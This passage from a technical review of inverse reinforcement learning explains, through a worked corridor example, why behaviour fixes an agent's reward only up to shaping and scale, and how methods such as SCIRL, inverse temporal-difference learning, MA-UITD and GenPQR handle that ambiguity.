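where ε_C is the classifier's error rate, R_max is the largest recovered reward in absolute size, and ε_Q measures how much errors in Ψ distort the comparison of actions. C is at least 1 and grows when other policies lead to states the demonstrator rarely visits. The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) make the guarantee demanding. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, C = 1 and a perfect Ψ, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time guarantees only that the gap is at most 9, when no gap could exceed 20.

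As with CSI, a perfect classifier and an exact Ψ make the demonstrator's policy the only optimal one for the recovered reward, but the theorem doesn't compare that reward with the true one. Klein and colleagues use a classifier that tries to score the demonstrated action at least 1 higher than the others while keeping the weights small. In the corridor, with exact successor features, it always returns a multiple of (1, −9), because the smallest weights that produce a given preference lie in that direction. With a light penalty, it returns (0.14, −1.22). The demonstrator is optimal under these weights, but they penalize a step nine times as much as they reward a pellet.

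SCIRL also needs successor features for actions the demonstrator did not take. Where the record has none, Klein and colleagues suggest a heuristic, which is to assume that any other action merely delays the demonstrator's action by one step:

Ψ(s, other action) = γΨ(s, demonstrated action)

In the corridor, the heuristic gives (0.9, 0.9) for staying in B instead of (0.9, 1.9), because it leaves out the features of the wasted step. The demonstrated action now leads by 0.1 × w·Ψ in every state, so the classifier raises the weights of whatever features the demonstrator meets. The demonstrator meets steps at least as often as pellets, and with a light penalty the classifier returns weights of (5, 5). An agent with these weights would stay in the corridor forever, collecting 5 per step. Klein and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover the heuristic, and in this example the heuristic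 reverses the conclusion.

The heuristic nevertheless worked well on the simulated motorway from the CSI experiments. The observer described each situation with 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. It received between 9 and 400 transitions and used the heuristic to estimate Ψ from single drives. After about 100 transitions, a driver trained on SCIRL's reward did as well as one from Abbeel and Ng's method, which had full knowledge of the environment, and both came close to the demonstrator. With 400 transitions, SCIRL was about a hundred times faster than Abbeel and Ng's method. A classifier without successor features did worse after 400 transitions than SCIRL after about ten. Rewarding whatever the demonstrator meets makes sense here, since a good driver spends most of its time in situations that are good for it.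 As with CSI, good driving doesn't show whether any of the 729 weights was right.

### Learning the features as well: inverse temporal-difference learning

SCIRL requires the features to be known in advance. Filos and colleagues asked whether an observer could learn them by watching several agents with different goals in the same environment. They assume that all the agents share one set of features Φ, while each agent k has its own weights w^k and successor features Ψ^k. The observer learns all of these by alternating between two losses.

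The behaviour loss is the average of

−log [ exp(w^k·Ψ^k(s,a)) / Σ exp(w^k·Ψ^k(s,b)) ]

over agent k's recorded choices, where the sum runs over all actions b. It treats the agent as soft-optimal and adjusts w^k and Ψ^k until the observed actions become probable. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights encourages each agent to depend on few features.

The inverse temporal-difference loss then connects the successor features to the features of single steps. It is the average length of the vector

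Φ(s,a) + γΨ^k(s′,a′) − Ψ^k(s,a)

Normally a learner knows Φ and adjusts Ψ to make this vector small. In the first version of their paper, Filos and colleagues instead adjust only Φ. In the final version, they freeze only the next-step term and adjust Φ and Ψ(s,a) together. Agent k's reward is then w^k·Φ(s,a).

With only one agent, the weight can be 1, which makes Ψ equal to Q and Φ equal to the reward. The method then amounts to the first view, with the next state's value taken from the next action. The level of the values in each state is still unknown. Filos and colleagues prove a theorem that allows for this. When both losses reach their minimum, the inferred reward equals the true reward divided by the agent's temperature, plus c(s) − γc(s′) for some unknown function c of the state.

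Because the agents share one set of features, watching more of them can narrow this down, but only if there are fewer features than agents. Otherwise the observer can choose any Q that fits each agent's choices, make the reward that explains each Q a separate feature, and give each agent a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the rest. Both losses are then as low as they can be. In FruitBot, a video game in which a robot collects fruit, Filos and colleagues learned 64 features from three agents.

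To test the inferred rewards, they trained a new agent on them and measured how much true reward it earned, as a share of what the same learner earned when trained on the true reward:

| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temporal-difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Copying actions | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL (imitation without an explicit reward) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
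| GAIL (adversarial imitation) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The method led clearly in Roundabout, a driving simulator, and by less in CoinGrid, a small grid with coloured coins. In FruitBot, all four methods did poorly and the differences were small. These are again scores for behaviour, averaged over three runs.

In CoinGrid, the first three learned features were most active at red, green and yellow coins respectively, although nobody had told the observer that colours mattered. That is encouraging, but the weights on learned features have no fixed meaning. The observer could double a feature and halve its weight, or replace two features with their sum and difference and adjust the weights to match, without changing any inferred reward. According to Filos and colleagues, the size of the weights can also reflect how greedily an agent pursues its goal, so an agent with large weights may care more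 or may just choose less randomly.

An observer that acts in the same environment can use its own rewards to improve the features. The full method, ΨΦ-learning, does this by also fitting the observer's rewards as w_own·Φ. This assumes less than the second view does, because the observer contributes its knowledge of what can matter but doesn't presume that the others want the same things. In the roundabout, the full method raised the accuracy of predicting other drivers' actions in unseen data from a little over 80% to about 95%.

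### What changes when the features are fixed

With hand-chosen features f, the inverse temporal-difference loss has no features left to learn, and the observer goes back to learning Ψ forwards. If the actions' successor features come from the agent's observed continuation, they don't depend on w either. Minimising the behaviour loss over w is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between successor features. This problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

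Fixing the features also removes most of the freedom in c(s). A learned Φ can absorb any offset c(s), while hand-chosen features can do so only if c(s) − γc(s′) is itself a weighted sum of them. In the corridor one such offset remains, so the weights are determined only up to multiples of (9, 1). The sparsity penalty is a poor way to choose among them, because the weights with the smallest total absolute size that satisfy w₁ − 9w₂ = 19 are (0, −2.1), which would mean that the agent has no interest in the pellet.

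*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) is a compromise between choosing features by hand and learning them from other agents. The observer first practises many tasks with known rewards in the same environment, and learns features that can express all of those rewards. When it meets a new agent, it keeps these features fixed and updates only the weights and successor features, starting from the average weights of its practice tasks. In one test, the observer had practised collecting one kind of fruit at a time, and then watched an agent that preferred red fruit to orange in a ratio of 80 to 20 and avoided green.

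The method, BASIS, surpassed its rivals' final performance with less than a third of the demonstrations, both in fruit-picking and in two driving simulators. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the inferred reward with the true reward at each step, which most studies don't do, and BASIS had the smallest error in all three environments. But after 10,000 fruit-picking demonstrations, the resulting agent earned only 25, compared with the demonstrator's 40. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation is that somebody has to design practice tasks relevant to what the new agent wants. That takes much the same knowledge as choosing features by hand.

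### Several observed agents at once

All these methods treat any other agents as part of the environment. Filos and colleagues explicitly exclude strategic situations, in which an agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do. An observer that ignores those expectations can conclude that an agent dislikes an outcome when it is only being cautious about what others might do.

Suppose an agent can collect a small gem alone or walk to a large one that it can only collect with a partner. The small gem is worth 1 and the large one 6. If the agent expects its partner to come one time in ten, the large gem is worth 0.6 on average, so the agent takes the small one. An observer that assumes the partner would certainly come infers that the large gem is worth less than the small one. If the observer instead uses the agent's own expectation, it compares successor features of (1, 0) and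 (0, 0.1) and infers only that the large gem is worth less than ten small ones, which is true.

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into inverse temporal-difference learning. All agents share the reward features, which describe the state that a step leads to, but each agent i has its own weights w_i. The method starts with successor features for a joint action (one action for every agent) and averages them over agent i's belief about what the others will do in that state. The result, Ψ_i(s,a_i), depends only on agent i's own action, and agent i is soft-optimal with respect to w_i·Ψ_i.

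The observer can't see beliefs, so Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent correctly expects the others to behave as they do in the record. No separate model of the others is then necessary. After a recorded step, the target for Ψ_i(s,a_i) is

Φ(s′) + γΨ_i(s′,a′_i)

with the second term frozen. Whatever the others did has already influenced s′, so averaging over many recorded steps averages over their behaviour as well as over chance. This loss trains both the features and the successor features. Other beliefs would fit into the same framework, such as those of an agent that assumes its partners reason one step less far than it does.

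#### Choices from a continuous range

An animal can move in any direction by any distance, so the observer can't add up exp(w·Ψ) over all its possible actions. Zhang and colleagues replace the behaviour loss with a contrastive one. For each observed action, the observer draws K alternatives and minimises

−log [ exp(q⁺/τ) / (exp(q⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q⁻/τ)) ]

where q⁺ is the value w_i·Ψ_i of the observed action, the sum runs over the values q⁻ of the alternatives, and τ is a temperature. The observer thus learns to pick out the real action from a line-up.

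The alternatives are actions that the same agent took at other moments, which affects what the values mean. On its own, the loss is lowest when an action's score reflects how much more often the agent takes it in this state than it does overall. An action that the agent favours equally in every state therefore doesn't stand out. A soft-optimal agent in the corridor goes forward about 86% of the time overall, 87% in B and 85% in A. Minimising the loss would give gaps between its action values of 0.10 in B and −0.09 in A, but the true gaps are 1.9 and 1.71. The standard remedy is to subtract the logarithm of each action's overall frequency from its score inside the loss, but the published formula has no such term. The distortion matters less for an animal that moves in all directions about equally often. It doesn't arise in the experiments with a short list of actions, because Zhang and colleagues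 use the ordinary behaviour loss there.

#### Results in simulated games

They tested MA-UITD in three two-player games. In Spread, the players cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Push, one player tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to keep it away. In Gems, each player can collect private gems worth 1 or join the other in collecting one worth 6. The two rival methods were MA-AIRL, which is adversarial, and MAMQL, a relative of IQ-Learn that also averages over the other players. The table gives the correlation between inferred and true rewards on unseen steps:

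| Game and player | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.83 |
| Push, adversary | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Push, other player | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Gems | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.66 and 0.64 |

This is a much harder test than IQ-Learn's on Hopper, because an unknown offset c(s) doesn't cancel in the rewards for single steps. One reason MA-UITD does well may be that it assumes rewards depend only on the state a step leads to. This assumption rules out most offsets, because they would make the reward depend on the starting state too.

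The best result is also partly due to the experimenters' choice of inputs. In Spread, the reward features could depend only on the distances between players and landmarks and between players, which are the natural quantities for a game about covering landmarks. The competing methods used the same information, so the comparison is fair, but an observer of an unfamiliar agent would have to guess which inputs to include. In Gems, where the inputs were the players' positions, the correlation was lower and the ranking of steps was poor, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

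How well the players performed did not always match how accurate the inferred rewards were. In Gems, MAMQL's players earned 2.59 on average, not far below MA-UITD's 2.95 and the experts' 3.58, although MAMQL's inferred rewards were almost unrelated to the true ones. With continuous actions, MA-UITD's players earned 3.98 in Gems, more than the 3.34 earned by the experts they had learned from, but its adversary in Push did far worse than the expert.

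#### Leaders and followers among mice

Zhang and colleagues then analyzed recordings of five pairs of mice. Both mice in a pair had to enter the same zone of an arena to get a reward, and over time one became the leader and the other the follower. The researchers restricted the inferred reward to a sum of three parts, which depend on the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them.

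The leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on the leaders' own location. The followers' inferred rewards rose steeply when the partner was close, and at a short distance they were significantly higher than the leaders' (P = 0.026). Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the leader navigates towards places and the follower wants to stay near the leader.

Alternatively, a follower may care only about the food and stay close because the leader knows where to go. Successor features are meant to separate the two cases, since they credit closeness with the food it leads to. But the actual reward depends on both mice being in the same zone, which a sum of the three parts can't express exactly, so some of the value of meeting in the right place could appear as a liking for closeness everywhere. Nobody knows the mice's true rewards, so the inferred rewards can't be correlated with them.

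Zhang and colleagues look for a "representative" set of rewards and do not claim to recover the true ones. A set is compatible if, given each agent's beliefs, it makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives. They warn that rewards for states that don't appear in the record depend largely on the network and its penalties.

### Which future the agent has in mind

Successor features describe what the agent went on to meet. For w·Ψ to be the value the agent used to choose, the agent must have planned on that same future. This assumption fails for an agent that makes mistakes but plans as if it won't.

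Suppose the agent in the corridor evaluates its actions as if it will always go forward, but chooses by the soft-optimal rule and so stays 13% of the time in B and 15% in A. Its successor features, measured from its actual paths, include the extra steps and the delayed pellets. The gaps in its choices then imply that w₁ − 9w₂ is 16.8 in B and 16.6 in A, although the true figure is 19. An observer that knew the step weight was −1 would estimate the pellet weight at about 7.7 instead of 10. The estimates from the two cells differ only slightly, so the observer would have little reason to suspect a problem.

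The Gems demonstrations violate the assumption more severely. Half came from fully cooperative experts and half from fully competitive ones, so the measured successor features describe an average future that neither kind of expert followed. This may be one reason the inferred rewards were less accurate in Gems than in Spread.

The choices also have to follow the soft-optimal rule for their frequencies to reveal anything about the size of the weights. If an agent always goes forward, its choices never vary, so the behaviour loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and only the penalty or the end of training stops them. An agent that errs equally often however much is at stake, like the ghost in the Pacman experiment, appears to have equally strong preferences everywhere.

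When agents interact, each must also have correct beliefs about the others. Suppose the partner in the gem example comes half the time, but the agent believes it never will and so always takes the small gem. The observer computes successor features of (0, 0.5) for the walk to the large gem and concludes that this gem is worth less than two small ones, although the agent values it at six.

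## Fourth view: behaviour fixes the reward only after a normalisation

On the third view, an observer with exact successor features and exact preference gaps still can't tell whether the corridor agent's weights are (10, −1), (19, 0) or (1, −2). On the fourth view, the observer should expect this, because choices alone never determine a value function. Anyone who infers one from behaviour has added an assumption, and the recovered weights depend on it. The observer should therefore choose that assumption openly, as a normalisation, which is an extra condition, such as a known reward for one action, that selects one reward among those that fit equally well.

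### Why choices leave the level of the values open

An agent chooses by comparing the values of the actions available in its present state. Suppose the observer adds some amount c(s) to all of them:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s)

The best action is still the best. A soft-optimal agent also chooses as before, because adding c(s) multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels from the probabilities. The value of the state rises by c(s) as well, whether the observer computes it as a maximum, an average or a soft maximum. The implied reward becomes

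Q(s,a) + c(s) − γE[V(s′) + c(s′)] = R(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

Adding c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to a reward is reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that it never changes which policies are best. Over a whole path, all the added terms cancel except c at the starting state, so every policy gains the same amount.

Engineers use this freedom to guide learning agents. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds shaping terms that indicate how close a state is to the goal, and the best policy stays the same even if those indications are wrong. When episodes are finite, this requires only that the offset be zero wherever an episode ends.

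In the corridor, let the observer add the same c to all values in A and B and leave the goal at zero. The implied reward for the move into the goal rises from 9 to 9 + c. For every other move it rises from −1 to −1 + c − 0.9c = −1 + 0.1c. The regression then returns weights of (10 + 0.9c, −1 + 0.1c), with no temporal-difference error left on any move:

| c | Pellet weight | Step weight |
|---|---|---|
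| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 5 | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 19 | 0 |
| −12 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

In the last row the agent dislikes the pellet, and eats it only because that ends the episode.

These changes don't show in the agent's behaviour because two effects balance. Suppose the agent receives 1 more reward at every step. It now has a reason to delay eating the pellet, since eating it ends the extra reward. An extra 1 per step for ever is worth 10, of which 9 comes after the present step. Raising the pellet weight by 9 exactly offsets the loss of that 9, so the agent behaves as before.

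This view changes how to read several earlier results. In the sympathy study, nothing fixed the level of the classifier's scores, and the inferred weight for opening a door changed sign between layouts. Correct predictions of choices are not enough to support EMOTE's claim to find a unique reward. MA-UITD accepts the ambiguity and looks only for a "representative" set of rewards.

Cao and colleagues count how many numbers behaviour leaves free. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n free. They also prove that for any value function, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. The corridor has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves c(A) and c(B) free. The two features require staying in A, staying in B and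 moving from A to B to have the same reward, so c(A) = c(B) and only one number remains free.

If an agent is soft-optimal and its values include the randomness bonus, an observer who knows the temperature can determine its reward from its behaviour, up to shaping. Kang credits this result to economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, though rewards for situations that never arise also remain undetermined.

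The behaviour of other kinds of agent can leave more of the reward undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the result depends on using entropy as the bonus for randomness, which keeps the probability of every action above zero. With some other bonuses, the agent gives poor actions zero probability. We can then tell from the record that those actions were worse, but not by how much, just as we can infer only that w₁ > 9w₂ from an agent that always goes forward.

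The freedom also grows if the reward may depend on which next state occurs. With three states and two actions, there are then 18 rewards, one for each combination of state, action and next state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts at least 14 numbers that the observer can vary without changing the value of any policy from the start. Most of this freedom comes from moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If the lever yields a prize half the time, an agent that receives 1 for each prize has the same reason to pull it as an agent that receives 0.5 for every pull.

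### The scale is a separate unknown

Offsets change the level of the values. The scale of the values is also unknown, because doubling both the temperature and every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, lists this and shaping as separate reasons why rewards aren't unique.

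In the corridor, given both freedoms, any weights with w₁ > 9w₂ produce the observed frequencies exactly at some temperature. An observer that doesn't know the temperature therefore learns no more from a soft-optimal agent's frequencies than from an agent that always goes forward.

For many purposes, an error in scale is less serious than an error in level, because a pellet is still worth ten steps when the scale is wrong. An error in level can reverse the sign of a weight, as it does for the pellet when c = −12.

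### When linear features are enough

A linear reward can remove the ambiguity, because the observer can solve for the weights and the values together. Take an agent with a temperature of 1 whose values include the randomness bonus. The logarithm of each choice probability is then Q(s,a) − V(s), and substituting the Bellman equation gives

w·f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = log π(a|s)

for every state and action. The right side comes from behaviour. The left side is linear in the unknowns, which are the weights and one value per state.

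Such an agent in the corridor, with weights of (10, −1), goes forward 85% of the time from B and 83% of the time from A. Its probabilities give four equations:

w₁ + w₂ − V(B) = −0.16
w₂ − 0.1V(B) = −1.92
w₂ + 0.9V(B) − V(A) = −0.19
w₂ − 0.1V(A) = −1.74

The four equations hold for the true weights, with V(B) = 9.16 and V(A) = 7.44. They also hold if the observer adds 9 to w₁, 1 to w₂ and 10 to both values. The equations therefore do not have a unique solution for the four unknowns, but they do show that B is worth 1.72 more than A.

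In general, suppose two solutions differ by u in the weights and by c(s) in the values. Subtracting their equations gives

u·f(s,a) = c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

for every state and action. The right side is a shaping term. If no nonzero weighted sum of the features is a shaping term, both sides must be zero everywhere. The values then agree, because c(s) = γE[c(s′)] everywhere is possible only if c is zero. The weights agree too, provided that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. This is the condition under which linear features determine the reward. The corridor violates it because 9 times the pellet feature plus the step feature equals the shaping term with c = 10 in both cells.

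Adding an exit to the corridor would satisfy the condition. Suppose the agent could leave from either cell, and that leaving ends the episode and has features (0, 0). Any weighted sum of these features is zero, while the shaping term for leaving is c(s), so c must be zero. The observer could then compare every other action with one whose value is exactly 0. But the agent would leave B only about once for every 8,100 times it went forward (e⁹ ≈ 8,100), so the observer may need a very long record to infer the reward, even though behaviour determines it in principle.

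Dropping features can also satisfy the condition, but it is dangerous because it can hide an assumption. If the observer uses only the pellet feature, the equations have a unique solution, a pellet weight of 19, which predicts every choice perfectly. But the observer gets this answer only by leaving out steps, which implicitly assumes that their weight is zero.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state has a similar effect. Cao and colleagues work out when such a reward exists and when it is unique. For many records there is none, because the agent's choices would have to satisfy more equations than there are unknowns. The corridor record does have one, and it is unique. It gives −2.11 for each step in either cell and nothing for the pellet. An observer could confirm that this reward exists, is unique and explains all the behaviour, and still be wrong about what the agent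 wants.

### Anchoring the reward to something known

The direct remedy is to add information that behaviour can't provide. If the observer knows that each step gives the corridor agent a reward of −1, then w₂ = −1, and the equation w₁ − 9w₂ = 19 gives w₁ = 10. An action with a known reward is an anchor. Economists have used anchors for decades, usually by assigning zero reward to doing nothing or keeping the status quo, as Rust did in his model of when to replace bus engines.

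The anchor has to be correct. An error of 0.5 in the step weight becomes an error of 4.5 in the pellet weight. An observer that sets the step weight to zero for convenience infers a pellet weight of 19. A nonzero anchor also has units, so the observer needs to know the temperature. If the agent's temperature were 2 instead of 1, an observer that assumed 1 would find w₁ − 9w₂ = 9.5 and, with the correct anchor of −1, infer a pellet weight of 0.5. A zero anchor avoids this problem because a wrong temperature then rescales all the rewards equally.

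A common convention requires the rewards in each state to average zero over the actions. In the corridor, this gives 1.73 for eating the pellet and 1.41 for moving from A to B, a step whose true reward is −1. These numbers validly label one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, but they don't describe what the agent likes.

#### GenPQR: from policy to Q to reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns normalisation into a general method, Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR). The observer chooses a reference policy μ and states what reward g(s) that policy earns on average in each state. An anchor is the special case in which μ always takes one action. GenPQR then has three stages:

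1. **Policy.** A classifier estimates log π(a|s), the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities.
2. **Q.** The observer solves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′)], where the sum runs over the actions a′ in the next state.
3. **Reward.** The reward is R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The Q in the second stage is the value of following μ when the reward at each step is log π − g, not the agent's own action-value function. The equation contains no maximum, so it is linear, and it has exactly one bounded solution because γ is below 1. Standard methods for evaluating a policy from recorded data, including temporal-difference learning, can estimate Q. One such method repeats an ordinary regression, each time holding fixed the previous estimate of Q for the next state.

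In the corridor, let staying be the anchor, with a reward of −1. Staying in B leads back to B, so Q(B, stay) = −1.916 + 1 + 0.9 × Q(B, stay), which gives −9.16. Going forward from B ends the episode, so Q(B, forward) = −0.16 + 1 = 0.84. The reward for going forward from B is therefore 0.84 + 9.16 − 1 = 9. The same calculation gives −1 for the step from A to B. Regressing these rewards on the features gives (10, −1). Changing the sign of Q(B, stay) gives 9.16, the agent's value for B, so the anchor determines the missing level.

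The paper also bounds the error. Apart from a factor that grows when the agent rarely takes the reference actions, the error in the reward is at most the error in estimating Q plus

(1 + γ√C / (1 − γ)) × the error in log π

where C is at least 1 and measures how well the record covers the states that μ would visit. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is therefore at least 10. The corridor shows why. If the observer's estimate of log π(stay|B) is wrong by 0.1, its value for B is wrong by 1. Small probabilities make this worse, because their logarithms are hard to estimate.

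#### Does the method recover known rewards?

The experiments use simulated agents with five-dimensional states, usually five actions, and one action whose reward really is zero. They compare GenPQR with its predecessor, DeepPQR, which estimates the values it needs only from transitions where the agent took the anchor action. Both methods start from the same estimate of the policy:

| Record | DeepPQR, squared error | GenPQR, squared error | DeepPQR, correlation | GenPQR, correlation |
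|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trajectories, rare anchor | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 trajectories, rare anchor | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 trajectories, common anchor | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, because GenPQR also learns from transitions with other actions. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's squared error exceeds 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5.

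A further comparison supports the fourth view more directly, because it shows that a method can predict the agent's choices accurately and still recover a useless reward. Several methods used the same policy estimate, so they predicted the choices equally well, but their correlations with the true reward ranged from −0.01, for a reward that depends only on the state, to 0.72, for GenPQR. Using the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward gave 0.37.

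A normalisation can also come from data. A hospital might know how patients in each condition usually fared without knowing which treatment each one received. GenPQR needs only the average reward in each state, which the outcomes give, and the policy, which a separate record of treatments gives. In a simulation with 20 actions, 100 trajectories of outcomes gave about the same error as the anchor. With 5,000, the squared error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the anchor.

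In all these simulations, the anchor was true and the agents followed the assumed choice rule. The results show that the method estimates a normalised reward well, but an observer of a real agent needs independent reasons to believe that the anchor is true.

An observer that estimates reward weights also needs to know how precise they are. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) treat the weights as the best linear approximation to the normalised reward, which is the reward regression again. They derive corrections for the errors that flexible classifiers and value estimates introduce, which gives them valid confidence intervals. These intervals account for sampling error, but they treat the normalisation and the discount factor as known.

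### Watching the agent in other circumstances

An observer that knows no rewards may be able to vary the agent's environment instead. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes representational ambiguity, which it treats as superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which an observer can remove by watching the agent in other environments. If the observer can choose any environments, the number it needs grows logarithmically with the number of states.

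Suppose that a second agent in the corridor has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. For this agent, going forward from B is worth 9 and staying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 9 = 3.5. The gap of 5.5 gives the observer a new equation:

0.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 5.5

so w₁ − w₂ = 11. Together with w₁ − 9w₂ = 19 from the first agent, this gives w₂ = −1 and w₁ = 10. The earlier ambiguity disappears because the impatient agent needs different compensation. With γ = 0.5, an extra payment of 1 per step for ever is worth 2, and only 1 of that comes after the present step. Raising the pellet weight by 9 would overcompensate this agent, and its choices would show it.

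The observer has to know the temperature to get the numbers 10 and −1. If both agents share an unknown temperature, the observer can still infer that a pellet is worth ten steps, but it can't if their temperatures may differ.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two soft-optimal agents that share a reward but differ in discount factor, or act in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to an additive constant. In the corridor, the constant is also determined because the reward after the episode ends is fixed at zero. Where episodes can end, adding a constant can change behaviour. Adding 3 to the reward for every step in the corridor would give weights of (10, 2), and the agent would stay there for ever. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only when something controls the length of the episodes.

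Many changes to the environment, such as a longer corridor or a slippery floor on which some steps fail, reveal nothing new about the reward. As long as the pellet is the only way out and γ stays at 0.9, raising the pellet weight by 9 still compensates for raising the step weight by 1. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the observer learns too little if some change to the reward counts as shaping in both the old environment and the new one. An exit without a pellet would help, because an agent that used it would lose the extra reward for later steps and get no extra pellet reward in return.

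*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that an observer can run before collecting any choices from two agents. The agents share a reward but have different value functions, so each state contributes two unknown values, and each state and action contributes one equation. The observer puts the known discount factors and transition probabilities in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The agents' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states. A second version of the test includes hand-chosen features and is easier to pass with fewer of them.

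Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards remain hidden however many agents the observer watches. Suppose nothing the agents do affects the weather. An agent may love sunshine, but it can't act to get more of it, so its choices don't depend on this reward. The observer could add any reward for sunshine and predict the same behaviour in every environment. Prices in a large market are a similar case, because a small investor can't affect them.

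Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise answer because, as Cao and colleagues point out, estimation errors grow when the equations are nearly the same. If the second corridor agent had a discount factor of 0.89, its true gap in B would be 1.99. An observer that recorded the agent going forward 88.5% of the time instead of 88% would measure 2.04 and infer weights of (14.5, −0.5). With a discount factor of 0.5, the same error of 0.05 would give about (10.1, −0.99).

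A deadline can replace the second agent. If the corridor agent is in B with one move left, going forward earns w₁ + w₂ and staying earns w₂, so the gap is w₁. With two moves left, the gap is 0.1w₁ − 0.9w₂, as before, and the observer can solve for both weights from the two gaps. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for agents with a known deadline and a reward that doesn't change over time, under conditions on which states the agent can reach. But with a gap of 10, the agent would stay in B on its last move only about once in 22,000 times.

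### Separating altruism from an agent's own reward

Observers of several agents face a further ambiguity. A porter who holds a door for a colleague may enjoy holding doors, or may care that the colleague gets through. Watching the porter with a colleague who has no use for the door might settle the question, but watching the same pair for longer doesn't.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop this idea. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on the reward

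R_i = r_i + λ_i × (the average of r_k over the other agents k)

where r_i is its own reward and λ_i is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives its own reward and the others' average equal weight, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. This resembles the sympathetic reward that Senadeera and colleagues built into their learner, but here the observer has to infer the weight on others from behaviour.

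Even if the observer knows every λ, observing one group determines each agent's own reward only up to shaping. A different group provides the second environment, because the transitions agent i faces depend on the other agents' moves. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups, and each pair of groups passes a rank test like the one above, the observer can determine every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. In two-player games, for example, three agents make three pairs, and each agent appears in two of them.

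The proof assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, that each is equally altruistic towards everyone, and that the observer knows how random their choices are. It also assumes that each agent's choices are soft-optimal given how the others behave.

The practical method relaxes the last two assumptions. It samples policies that could have produced the record, then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly soft-optimal. In randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, it inferred altruism with an error of 0.024, where guessing gives an error of 1. With the same amount of data from only one group, its error was 0.352. MAMQL and MA-AIRL, the comparison methods from the MA-UITD study, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, also with one group.

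A second method, which assumes soft-optimal behaviour outright, did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), which the theorem doesn't guarantee. One possible reason is the method's prior that rewards are near zero, which is a kind of normalisation. The method lost its advantage in four-player games, where its accuracy fell as the record grew.

### When any reward that fits is good enough

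Defenders of the other three views can reply that many observers don't need the true reward. An observer that only wants to imitate the agent, or to rank policies in the same environment, can use any reward that fits the agent's behaviour. van der Laan and colleagues show that one such reward, the logarithm of the choice probabilities, also correctly predicts what the agent will do if it loses some of its options or starts choosing more carefully, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

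The inferred reward is also safe to use in some new environments. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which rewards that fit two agents also produce the best policy in a third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous. A longer corridor is a simple case, because all the weights that fit the original corridor lead to the same choices there.

An exit breaks the agreement, as in the longer corridor that the agent could leave at any time. All these weights fit the original record perfectly, but they predict different behaviour there:

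| Weights (pellet, step) | Longest walk the agent would make for the pellet |
|---|---|
| (10, −1) | 7 moves |
| (14.5, −0.5) | 13 moves |
| (19, 0) | Any distance |
| (−0.8, −2.2) | None; it leaves at once |

Using the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward does no better. Probabilities never exceed 1, so their logarithms are never positive, and an agent maximising this reward would take any exit it finds that carries no penalty.

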